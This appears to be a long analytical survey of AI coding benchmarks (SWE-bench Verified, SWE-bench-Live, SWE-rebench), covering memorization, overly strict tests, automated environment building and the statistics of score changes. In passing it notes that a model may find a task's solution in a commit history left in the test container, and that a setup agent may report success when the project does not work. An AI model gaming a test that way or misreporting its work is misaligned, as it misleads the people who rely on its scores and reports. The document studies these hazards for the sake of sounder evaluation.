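*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes a different experiment, in which a program rewords the issue, renames files, classes and functions, reorders the code within files, and rewrites the code around the bug without changing what it does. The resolved rate fell from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In one Django task, an agent produced the same patch in both versions of the project, but took 37 steps in the original and 217 in the altered one.

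These drops reflect legitimate familiarity with the code as well as memorized answers. A programmer who knows Django well would also be slower if somebody renamed everything in it. As a control, the experiment included 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and the model resolved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks this model resolved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

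For recent models, then, the estimates run from almost nothing to about 11 points, and the higher ones include ordinary familiarity with well-known projects.

### Tests that reject correct answers

In the same 2026 report, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the tasks so faulty that even the best programmer or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests that required details of one particular solution, 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

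The Pylint task mentioned earlier is an example of tests that are too strict, because they require a function name, `get_annotation`, that the issue doesn't state. The issue asks for a diagram tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If a solution has no function with that name, Python can't load the test file, and the solution fails before any test checks a diagram.

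A task from SymPy shows the other main fault. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

All these tasks had passed the 2024 review. The share of faulty tasks is so high partly because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so that share doesn't apply to the other 362.

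In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and decide whether the tests would reject any reasonable correct solution. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those whose tests human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In one flagged task, a date field in Django crashes when given a very large year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue, but the test also requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0".

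Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests of flagged tasks and regraded old submissions. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% now passed. Some of these are probably wrong, because looser tests also accept incorrect patches. When they loosened the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. They therefore treat the gain from looser tests, 33 to 60 tasks for each of the top 30 submissions, as an upper limit on the credit that submissions lose because tests are too strict.

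### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI's figure of 59.4% corresponds to 82 of the 138 tasks. If g is the share of the other 418 tasks that a model solves, and f is the share of the 82 faulty ones, its score on the whole benchmark is

S = (418g + 82f)/500.

A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, which seemed close to that limit.

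On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The new model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which Codesota's *Claude Mythos Preview* page lists as the highest of 81 recorded results. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had scored 80.8%. In the LessWrong discussion *claude mythos system card preview*, a commenter who had expected scores to level off well below 100% wrote that they had not been sure 93.9% was possible.

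By the formula, a model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least 63% of the faulty tasks, or about 52 of them, even if it solved all the others. If it missed 2% of the others, it must have passed 73% of the faulty ones. So 84% is not a hard limit. A model can pass many of the faulty tasks without having described or solved the problem any better than its rivals. It may match the original programmer's choice of name or wording by luck, infer it from the project's conventions, or have memorized it in training. It may also find the solution during the test, for instance in a commit history left in the container.

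Faulty tests make memory matter more. A strong model can usually solve a task with fair tests by reasoning, so memory adds little. But when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, only a few of the many correct solutions pass, and remembering the name can decide the result. As models improve, they all come close to solving every fair task, so the differences between their scores depend increasingly on the faulty ones. Two models that each solve 97% of the 418 other tasks, but 20% and 60% of the faulty ones, would score 84.4% and 90.9%. The second would look much better at programming, although it might only remember more names from Django's release notes.

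Anthropic checked for memorization. According to hugobowne.github.io's *swe bench*, a summary of the system card, a Claude model compared each patch with the original solution and estimated the probability that it came from memory. It looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If a task looked memorized for any of the models, Anthropic removed it from all their scores. *Section 6*, another page of the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview's gains held up however strict the threshold was, so the improvement is unlikely to come mainly from recited patches. The check is less informative for cases like `edit_only`, where a model recalls one name and writes the rest of the patch itself, because such a patch may not look memorized.

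Anthropic has continued to report scores on the benchmark. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that memorization screens flag some of the problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice in July 2026 after finding many faulty tasks there too.

Aggarwal and Hu suggest a way to test how models pass tests that require details the issue doesn't state. Researchers could ask models for those details, once with only the issue and once with the repository as well, and compare models with different release dates. A model that can give the required name only when it sees the repository has probably worked it out from the code, while one that can give an arbitrary name without the repository probably remembers it.

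## SWE-bench-Live: building environments without human labour

A steady supply of new tasks would fix a stale benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, but each task needs an execution environment, and people used to prepare these by hand. SWE-bench-Live, which Microsoft researchers released in May 2025, uses a language model to prepare them instead.

### Why environments took so long

A Python project usually relies on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and it may also need system libraries or a particular version of Python. The project's setup instructions are often incomplete. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) describe environment setup as the most labour-intensive step in building this kind of benchmark. They cite SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents, whose makers spent more than 200 hours setting up environments.

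That is about five minutes per task, but the tasks came from only 11 repositories, so each repository took about 18 hours. At that rate, the 93 repositories in the first release of SWE-bench-Live would have needed about 1,700 hours, not counting later updates.

Zhang and colleagues build a separate environment for each task, starting from the exact commit before the fix, whereas SWE-bench uses one for each release version of a project.

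### How RepoLaunch builds an environment

The program that does this is RepoLaunch. It works in five steps:

1. A language model looks through the list of files in the repository and picks out those likely to explain the setup, such as installation guides and the configuration of the project's own automatic checks.
2. The model reads these files and chooses a base image, a ready-made container with an operating system and a suitable version of the language.
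3. A setup agent, which is a model that can run commands, installs the project in the container and tries to get its tests to pass. It reads the output of each command before choosing the next, and it can search the web for help with errors.
4. A second agent finds a command that reports the result of every test separately, and runs it. If the setup isn't good enough, it passes the errors back to the setup agent for another try.
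5. Once the second agent accepts the setup, RepoLaunch saves the container as an image that anyone can download.

The second agent checks the first one's work, because the first may report success when the project doesn't work. The second agent's instructions let it accept a few failing tests as long as most pass. This rarely makes a task unfair, since a test that fails both before and after the fix isn't used in grading, but it leaves some of the project's functions untested.

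A capable setup agent could also fix the bug that the task is about, so RepoLaunch normally has no tool for editing files. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the agent on 152 tasks from existing benchmarks. It built 84.9% of them with the editing tool but 78.9% without it.

### Hiding packages from the future

Old code often fails when it runs with new packages. Suppose that in March 2024 a project listed the numerical package NumPy as a dependency without specifying a version. Python's installer, pip, picks the newest version it can find. In March 2024 it would have installed NumPy 1, but now it would install NumPy 2, which came out in June 2024 and removed functions that older code uses. The project would break even though its own code had not changed.

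Zhang and colleagues use what they call a "time machine", which sends pip's requests through a server that hides every package version released after the commit date. The installer still picks the newest version available, which is now the one a developer would have received at the time. They report that this made setup succeed much more often.

### From 8,577 repositories to 1,319 tasks

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues found 8,577 GitHub repositories that were mainly in Python and had more than 1,000 stars. Of these, 3,316 also had more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks and at least 60% of their code in Python. Of those, 2,609 had a valid open-source licence.

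Their program then collected pull requests much as SWE-bench's did, but matched them to issues more reliably and kept only issues from January 2024 onwards. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. The three largest contributors, Conan, cfn-lint and Matplotlib, supply about a quarter of the tasks, whereas Django and SymPy alone supply more than half of SWE-bench's.

Each task had to pass the same trial as in SWE-bench, with at least one fail-to-pass test. Because some tests pass or fail by chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated the trial several times and discarded tasks whose results varied. A test that passes half the time, regardless of the code, has a one-in-four chance of failing before the patch and passing after it, which would make it look like a valid fail-to-pass test. The chance of this happening in all of three separate trials is (1/4)<sup>3</sup>, or 1.6%.

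Repeated runs are much less likely to catch tests that rarely fail. A test that fails once in a hundred runs has a 94% chance of passing all six runs in three trials and becoming a pass-to-pass test. The median SWE-bench-Live task has 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench. If even one of them fails by chance, a correct answer is marked wrong.

The trial can also let through tasks whose tests require a function name not given in the task, because Zhang and colleagues count a test as failing on the old code even if it stops with an error. SWE-bench's filter for import and attribute errors was meant to exclude such tasks.

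### Other languages and Windows

In September 2025, the project's developers extended RepoLaunch to other languages and to Windows, as Li and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. Projects in compiled languages such as C++ and Rust need rebuilding after every change, and their testing tools report results in many formats. A third agent therefore writes the shortest set of commands that rebuilds the project and a small program that extracts the test results.

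In these languages, one missing function can stop the whole test program from building, so Li and colleagues also accept tests that could not run before the fix. To limit unfair tasks, they have a language model compare the tests with the issue. The model rejects tasks whose tests require something the issue doesn't state and tasks whose issue gives away the solution.

An early version of the SWE-bench-Live paper shows how many candidates survived. The Windows row contains tasks in several languages about problems specific to Windows, and the other rows are for Linux.

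| Tasks | Candidates | Environment built | Has a fail-to-pass test | Accepted by the model | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,200 | 906 | 169 | 100 | 8.3% |
| C and C++ | 400 | 297 | 67 | 48 | 12.0% |
| C# | 350 | 269 | 45 | 28 | 8.0% |
| Java | 350 | 267 | 88 | 62 | 17.7% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 700 | 483 | 236 | 162 | 23.1% |
| Go | 350 | 211 | 114 | 68 | 19.4% |
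| Rust | 350 | 259 | 62 | 45 | 12.9% |
| Windows | 400 | 258 | 72 | 50 | 12.5% |

RepoLaunch built between 60% and 77% of the environments. Most of the tasks lost after that step probably came from pull requests without a suitable test. On 152 tasks from existing benchmarks, all of which have suitable tests, RepoLaunch could build the project and read its test results in 107 cases, and it found the suitable tests in 98 of those.

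Those 98 tasks are 64% of the 152, so RepoLaunch loses about a third of good tasks. Some kinds of project are more likely to be lost than others. In C and C++, 61% of failed builds ran out of time or memory, partly because Li and colleagues limited each command to 30 minutes. Other builds failed because the project needed a database or an access key for a paid service. The benchmark therefore favours projects that are easy to run in a single container. Better models reduce the loss. RepoLaunch recovered 127 of the 152 tasks when it used Claude Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.

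Model fees are low, averaging about $1.70 per attempt overall and $0.66 for Python. Python yielded one accepted task per 12 candidates, so each accepted task cost roughly $8. SWE-rebench's simpler setup method costs about ten cents per attempt, but it succeeds only 20–30% of the time, by Li and colleagues' figures.

By late 2026, Li and colleagues had created 1,077 tasks in the multi-language set and 65 for Windows. The best combination of model and scaffold resolved 50.0% of the Java tasks, 37.5% of the Rust tasks and 30.0% of the Windows tasks.

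Li and colleagues credit newer models for the improvement over the roughly 15% that older models scored on the Python tasks. Some of the improvement may come from the check for unfair tasks, which the first Python release did not have. Comparisons within the new set are also rough, because they seem to have graded older and newer models on different numbers of tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score in C and C++, 43.8%, is 21 out of 48, but no whole number of solved tasks out of 48 gives GPT-5.5's 34.8%.

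### Why scores fell from 43% to 19%

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with three scaffolds. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the open-source scaffold OpenHands, resolved 19.25% of the full Python set. With the same settings, it resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that models and agents may have overfitted to SWE-bench, meaning that they do better on it than on similar work elsewhere.

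The 24-point gap is nearly ten times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance, even with only one run per test. But the two sets differ in much more than age.

A model that had memorised fixes from its training data should do better on older tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Claude dated 19 February 2025, so most of the issues had been public for months before its release, and some for more than a year. Yet its scores stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, apart from a slight dip near the end of 2024.

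This does not look like memory of older tasks, but a small effect is still possible. With about 250 tasks in each quarter, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of 3.5 points. A change in difficulty could also have hidden some contamination. Comparing the results with a control model's, as in the LiveCodeBench calculation, might have exposed it.

The flat scores also don't rule out contamination of SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks circulate in many copies, with their solutions and tests, while an ordinary fix from 2024 may appear in only a few places. A model could have memorized the Verified tasks but retained little of the ordinary fixes.

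**Familiar repositories.** Eight of SWE-bench's 12 repositories also supplied tasks for SWE-bench-Live. Claude resolved 22.96% of these 216 tasks and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other repositories, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for overfitting. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>]
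= √[(0.2296 × 0.7704)/216 + (0.1889 × 0.8111)/1,103] ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The gap of 4.1 points is only 1.3 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, so the published figures must be slightly off, but not by enough to matter here.)

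Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the tasks as independent. Four projects (Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray) supply 210 of the 216, so the result depends heavily on how hard those four are. Django, by far the largest source of SWE-bench tasks, supplies none, and SymPy supplies two. The comparison therefore hardly tests whether models are better at the projects that dominate SWE-bench.

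Zhang and colleagues point out that the familiar repositories are larger and that agents generally did worse on large ones, so the true advantage may be bigger than 4 points. But the familiar projects may also have clearer issues. Familiarity can't explain most of the fall, because Claude still scored 20 points lower on the tasks from those eight repositories than on SWE-bench Verified.

Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are quick fixes, whereas the median gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines across two files. Claude resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose gold patch changes fewer than five lines in a single file, close to its overall score on SWE-bench Verified, but hardly any of those whose patch touches more than seven files. SWE-bench-Live tasks also have many more pass-to-pass tests, which may have made them harder to pass.

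The tasks in the first release of SWE-bench-Live did not go through a human review like the one used for SWE-bench Verified. Such a review can change scores substantially. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original SWE-bench, and Claude's scores on the two differ by about the same factor.

Another estimate comes from the Python row of the table, where the model that checked for unfair tasks rejected 69 of 169. If the same share of the first release was unfair, and Claude failed all of those tasks, it would have scored about 33% on the rest. Its real score on fair tasks is probably lower, because the check also rejects tasks that give away the solution, and Claude may have passed some of these.

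Difficulty and task quality could therefore account for most of the 24-point gap. Memory probably contributed something, but even Wu and colleagues' highest difficulty-adjusted estimate for SWE-bench Verified, 11 points, would explain less than half the gap. A fairer test of memory would apply the same quality check to old and new tasks and compare those with patches of similar size.

### How often the tasks were renewed

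Zhang and colleagues planned to update the benchmark every month. Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* page on GitHub keeps a log of what happened:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | First release: 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories |
| June 2025 | Python set grows to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories |
| July 2025 | A language model selects 500 of the existing tasks for a "verified" subset |
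| September 2025 | Python set extended to August 2025, with a plan to add 50 tasks a month |
| January 2026 | First tasks in other languages |
| March 2026 | First Windows tasks |

In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues give a later count of 1,890 Python tasks from 223 repositories. In March 2026, the maintainers still promised "continuous monthly updates" on SWE-bench-Live's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, but the Python set had last changed on 18 September 2025. At the planned rate, it would have gained about 300 tasks in those six months. Gontier, Lacoste and Cabezas's *SWE-bench Live*, a later adaptation for other testing software, lists 1,895 tasks.

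Model fees don't explain the delay, since 50 Python tasks at $8 each would cost about $400 a month. Li and colleagues say a shortage of computing resources limited how many tasks they could create, because large projects need powerful machines to run their tests. They had also moved on to other languages. The first 413 tasks in those languages used pull requests from July and August 2025, so all were at least four months old when Microsoft released them in January.

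Microsoft froze the leaderboard's two task sets, a verified subset of 500 and a "lite" set of 300, so that scores from different months would remain comparable and testing would stay affordable. The issues in the lite set date from October 2024 to March 2025, and those in the verified subset from July 2024 to April 2025. New tasks go into a separate part of the dataset, so a model can appear on the leaderboard without attempting any of them.

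On 4 December 2025, Microsoft added results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and warned that Claude "might have seen the ground truth", since its knowledge cutoff was July 2025. All the tasks in both frozen sets predate that cutoff.

Only the August tasks in the Python set would have been fresh for such a model. July and August together yielded 100 tasks, so perhaps 50 were from August, and a score of 30% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points. Updates for September, October and November would have brought the number of fresh tasks to about 200 and halved the standard error.

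Microsoft says users have reported tasks becoming invalid over time, which might happen if a test contacts a website or depends on the current date. The date-limited package index can't prevent this, because it controls only what goes into the container. Microsoft recommends running the gold patches three times before an evaluation and leaving out tasks that fail. It also lets evaluators calculate scores from the tasks that still work on their own machines, so two published scores may cover slightly different sets of tasks.

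### When AI writes the solutions

A pipeline that collects new pull requests will increasingly collect ones that AI systems wrote. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), coding agents submitted nearly a million pull requests to more than 100,000 popular open-source GitHub repositories in 2025.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. In some repositories, agents had co-written most commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates 22.20–28.66% for February 2026, from a sample of 128,018 projects, and finds that agents fix bugs as well as add features.

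These percentages count projects with at least some use of agents. They don't measure the share of new pull requests that AI wrote, which could be much lower, or the share among those that become benchmark tasks. They also depend on visible traces, such as an agent's name on a commit, so they miss code that a programmer pastes in from a model without saying so. This evidence is not a solid basis for saying how AI-written code has changed the tasks in SWE-bench-Live.

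Agent-written code could plausibly raise or lower scores. If a model wrote both the gold patch and the tests, the tests may require names or wording that the same model, or a closely related one, would tend to choose again. That would give it an advantage even on tasks from after its training cutoff. Tasks would also be easier if they came from bugs that agents had already fixed. On the other hand, *Agentic Much?* finds that agents' contributions are larger than people's, and models did worst on tasks with large gold patches.

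Benchmark makers could measure this by labelling tasks whose pull requests show traces of an agent and recording which agent it was. If a model did unusually well, compared with other models, on tasks built from its own family's pull requests, that would suggest an advantage from shared habits.

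## SWE-rebench: monthly tasks and flagged scores

SWE-rebench, a benchmark from the cloud-computing company Nebius, also uses a language model to set up its environments. Its developers collected more than 21,000 Python tasks, mainly for training coding agents, and run a leaderboard on a much smaller set of recent ones. They aim to add new tasks every month, and they flag any score that contamination could have raised.

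### From 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks

To collect tasks for *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started from GitHub Archive, a public daily record of activity on GitHub. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. These came from more than 30,000 repositories, all with permissive licences and more than 75% of their code in Python.

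SWE-rebench kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue and changed 1 to 15 files, including both tests and other code.

| Stage | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to an issue | about 450,000 | 100% |
| Candidates after filtering | about 153,400 | 34% |
| Tasks with a working environment and valid tests | 21,336 | 4.7% |

SWE-rebench turned about one in seven candidates into tasks, compared with one in five for SWE-bench, which used environments prepared by hand. But SWE-rebench's tasks come from 3,468 repositories, far more than SWE-bench's 12.

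### Writing a recipe instead of exploring

RepoLaunch, the program behind SWE-bench-Live, gives a model a container and lets it try commands until the project works. Badertdinov and colleagues chose a cheaper method, in which the model only reads and writes text:

1. As in RepoLaunch, the model picks out the files that are likely to explain the installation.
2. It reads those files and writes a recipe, a structured list that gives the Python version, the packages to install, the commands to run and the command that starts the tests.
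3. An ordinary script follows the recipe in a container.
4. If something fails, the model reads the error log and corrects the recipe.

The model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote up to three recipes per task. Tasks from the same minor version of a project normally share an environment, which saves more work but assumes that the project's dependencies didn't change within that version.

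In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, trying one installation recipe per task worked for six tasks, trying three worked for eight, and trying ten worked for nine. An agent that could run commands also succeeded on eight with one attempt per task, but it used more computing than trying three recipes. Some of the failures were unrelated to installation. For example, the pipeline's software couldn't always read Django's test results because of their unusual format.

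Across the full collection, the method found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The tasks therefore come disproportionately from projects with clear instructions and standard testing tools.

After each successful installation, the pipeline records the exact version of every package, so that a later rebuild gives the same environment even if newer versions have been released. This doesn't help with old projects that already fail with today's packages. SWE-bench-Live addresses that problem with a date-limited package index. For the leaderboard, Nebius has since switched to an agent that installs projects interactively, according to a talk by Badertdinov (2026), in *SWE-rebench*.

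### Three conditions for the tests

The pipeline then runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch, as SWE-bench does. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the patch, every failing test passes after it, and every passing test still passes. A single test that fails both times eliminates the task, whereas SWE-bench ignores such tests. This stricter rule loses some good tasks, but it also removes environments in which part of the project doesn't work.

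Badertdinov and colleagues also found a weakness in SWE-bench's filter for import and attribute errors. These errors indicate that a test needs a function whose name can't be worked out from the issue. SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with error details switched off, which could hide the errors. SWE-rebench records these errors in the dataset and keeps affected tasks off the leaderboard.

### A classifier for faulty tasks

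To judge task quality at this scale, Badertdinov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on human ratings of SWE-bench tasks, collected for SWE-bench Verified. The trained model predicts whether an issue is clear, whether the task would take more than an hour, and whether the tests are fair. They tested it on 413 rated tasks held out from training.

Accuracy alone overstates how good the classifier is, because some answers are much more common than others. The third column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

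| Label | Classifier's accuracy | Always giving the common answer | Share of the rarer cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue clarity | 79% | 80% | 20% of unclear issues |
| Task complexity | 81% | 76% | 71% of tasks over an hour |
| Test correctness | 67% | 56% | 42% of faulty tests |

The clarity label is no more accurate than labeling every issue clear, and it misses four out of five unclear issues. The complexity label is the most useful of the three labels.

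For test correctness, 180 of the 413 tasks had faulty tests and 233 had sound ones. The classifier rejected about 76 of the faulty tasks and about 35 of the sound ones. Of the 302 tasks it accepted, about 104, or 34%, had faulty tests, compared with 44% before filtering.

The result for another collection depends on how many tasks are faulty to begin with. If that share is q, the share among the accepted tasks is

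0.58q / [0.58q + 0.85(1 − q)],

because the classifier lets through 58% of faulty tests and 85% of sound ones. With q at 20%, about 15% of the accepted tasks would still be faulty.

The first version of the leaderboard lacked even this modest protection. It used only the complexity label, to exclude the hardest tasks. The other two labels are in the dataset for users to filter by. One example task printed by Badertdinov and colleagues has an issue-clarity score of 3, the worst rating on the scale that the human reviewers used. The issue is a complaint that a new syntax "doesn't work", and the test checks the value of one internal counter.

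Nebius's later checks are more thorough. Badertdinov describes several rounds of filtering by language models, followed by trial runs with agents and a manual check of every task in the final monthly set. Nebius selects 10% more tasks than it needs, because some faults appear only when an agent attempts the task. One test required specific wording in an error message, and others depended on an outside website. In another incident, several containers' clocks were set to the 1970s, which broke tests that depended on the date.

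The manual check also covers whether a task is hard enough, since a task that every model solves can't help rank them. Filtering for difficulty makes the benchmark more useful for ranking current models but less useful for measuring progress. If Nebius replaces easy tasks with harder ones as models improve, scores may stay level even though the models are getting better.

In February 2026, Nebius began adding to some tasks the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call directly and that a solver would otherwise have to guess. This addresses the kind of fault found in SWE-bench Verified's `get_annotation` task, and lets Nebius keep larger tasks that it might otherwise discard. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish such hidden requirements, along with audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

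### The leaderboard's rules

The first leaderboard set had 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all based on issues from 2025. Each gold patch changed at most three files and contained at most 500 words, so the tasks were fairly small.

Nebius runs every SWE-rebench evaluation itself, using the same prompt and simple scaffold for each model. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and one command, then sees the output. Its context is limited to 128,000 tokens. On SWE-bench, developers submit their own results and may use elaborate scaffolds or several attempts per task.

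A common scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it can suit some models better than others. The original scaffold required models to write commands as plain text in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model built for programming, resolved only about 3% of the tasks because it often invented the output of commands or got stuck repeating formatting errors. Nebius later added a version that uses models' built-in tool calling. Nebius also lists a few commercial agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for reference.

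Each model attempts every task five times. The main score is the average resolved rate, and pass@5 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. The two can differ widely. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, resolved 12.2% of the March and April 2025 tasks on average but solved 27.6% at least once. Evaluation also takes considerable compute. One run of DeepSeek-V3 over the 294 tasks took about seven hours on 16 high-end processors.

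The leaderboard shows a score in red if any of the tasks it covers were created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, like LiveCodeBench's use of release dates for models without a published cutoff, and it flags many scores that are almost certainly clean. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a version date of 5 March 2026, so the leaderboard treats every task from February 2026 as potentially contaminated for that model, although few of those fixes are likely to have been in its training data.

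A missing flag is stronger evidence than a flag, because a model whose weights were public before an issue existed can't have trained on the fix. The guarantee is weaker for a closed model, since its developer could update it without changing the name. Even an unflagged score may be higher because the model already knows the repository, and the dates don't stop an agent from finding the solution during the test.

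### What the published error leaves out

SWE-rebench publishes a standard error with each score, based on the five runs. It measures how much the score would vary if Nebius tested the model again on the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with a different set of equally suitable tasks. The latter matters more when each month has only about 50 tasks.

Suppose that a model has probability p<sub>i</sub> of solving task i in one run. With N tasks and R runs, the full standard error of its score is given by

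SE² = V/N + W/(NR),

where V is the variance of p<sub>i</sub> between tasks and W is the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>), the variation between runs on the same task. The published figure covers only the second part. More runs shrink that part, but only more tasks can shrink the first.

Badertdinov and colleagues compared models' performance on tasks from January 2025 with their performance on tasks from March and April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only model they singled out as falling noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published standard errors for those scores are 0.79 and 1.09 points, which give the difference a standard error of 1.35 points. Based on these errors alone, a fall of 4.4 points looks far too large to be luck.

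The SWE-rebench paper doesn't give the number of tasks in each period, but readers can work it out from the pass@5 figures, since each must be a whole number of tasks divided by the total. All the January figures fit 117 tasks, and all the March–April figures fit 105. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 44.4% in January (52 of 117) and 39.0% in March–April (41 of 105).

For a set of N tasks, the full standard error of a score p can't be much more than √[p(1 − p)/N]. That gives

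√(0.311 × 0.689/117) ≈ 0.043 and √(0.267 × 0.733/105) ≈ 0.043,

or 6.1 points for the difference. This upper limit assumes that a model either always or never solves a given task. The pass@5 figures imply a lower limit of about 4.6 points. Either way, the fall is less than one standard error, and chance would produce one at least as large, in either direction, a third of the time or more.

The other models provide a further check, as in the LiveCodeBench calculation. Four of them came out before 2025, so their training data could not have included tasks from either period. Their scores rose by 1.9 points on average, which suggests that the later tasks were, if anything, slightly easier for them. The newer models, whose training data could have included the January tasks, had level scores on average. Contamination would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to mean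 much with so few tasks. GPT-4.1's fall accounts for about a quarter of the difference.

### Comparing the scores with SWE-bench Verified

Badertdinov and colleagues also compared seven open models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on the March–April tasks. They concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the Verified scores. The last column of this table shows what each model would have scored on SWE-rebench if it had lost 37% of its Verified score, the average loss for the seven models.

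| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Fall in points | Relative fall | Score after a 37% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 46% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 38% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 38% | 11.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 24% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 18% | 7.1% |
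| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 40% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 35% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost only 2.0, but Qwen started at just 11.3. If every model had lost 37% of its starting score, the results would be within about four points of those observed, and no difference would be much more than one standard error. So the table gives little reason to think that contamination helped some of these models more than others.

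The two DeepSeek models are the most suggestive pair. The March 2025 version beats the December 2024 version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 0.6 points on the new tasks, which might happen if its extra training helped mainly with the old benchmark. But the March version leads by 2.6 points on the January tasks, and by about one point over the two periods together.

A uniform fall could still come from contamination, if it had helped all seven models equally, but a difference in task quality would produce the same pattern. If 37% of SWE-rebench's tasks were impossible for any model and the rest were as hard as SWE-bench Verified's, every score would fall by 37%. SWE-rebench, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, warns that some of its tasks may be unsolvable or badly described, which may lower scores. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench eliminated more than two-thirds of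 the tasks, so 37% isn't implausible for tasks that people haven't reviewed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the fall comes from contamination.

### January and February 2026

According to the log in SWE-rebench (2026), Nebius last updated the leaderboard page in April 2026, when the newest tasks were 57 problems from February, drawn from 46 repositories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 65.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. On the 48 tasks from January, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 52.9% (AI-Radar, 2026).

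| System | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
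| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

Nebius changed the test for February, so the higher scores don't mean that all these systems became better programmers in a month. It removed an 80-step limit per task and the worked example in the prompt, and it added the function descriptions mentioned earlier. The tasks were also different, and since all the systems attempted the same ones, an easier month would raise all their scores together. Even without the changes to the test, Opus 4.6's 13.6-point rise would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

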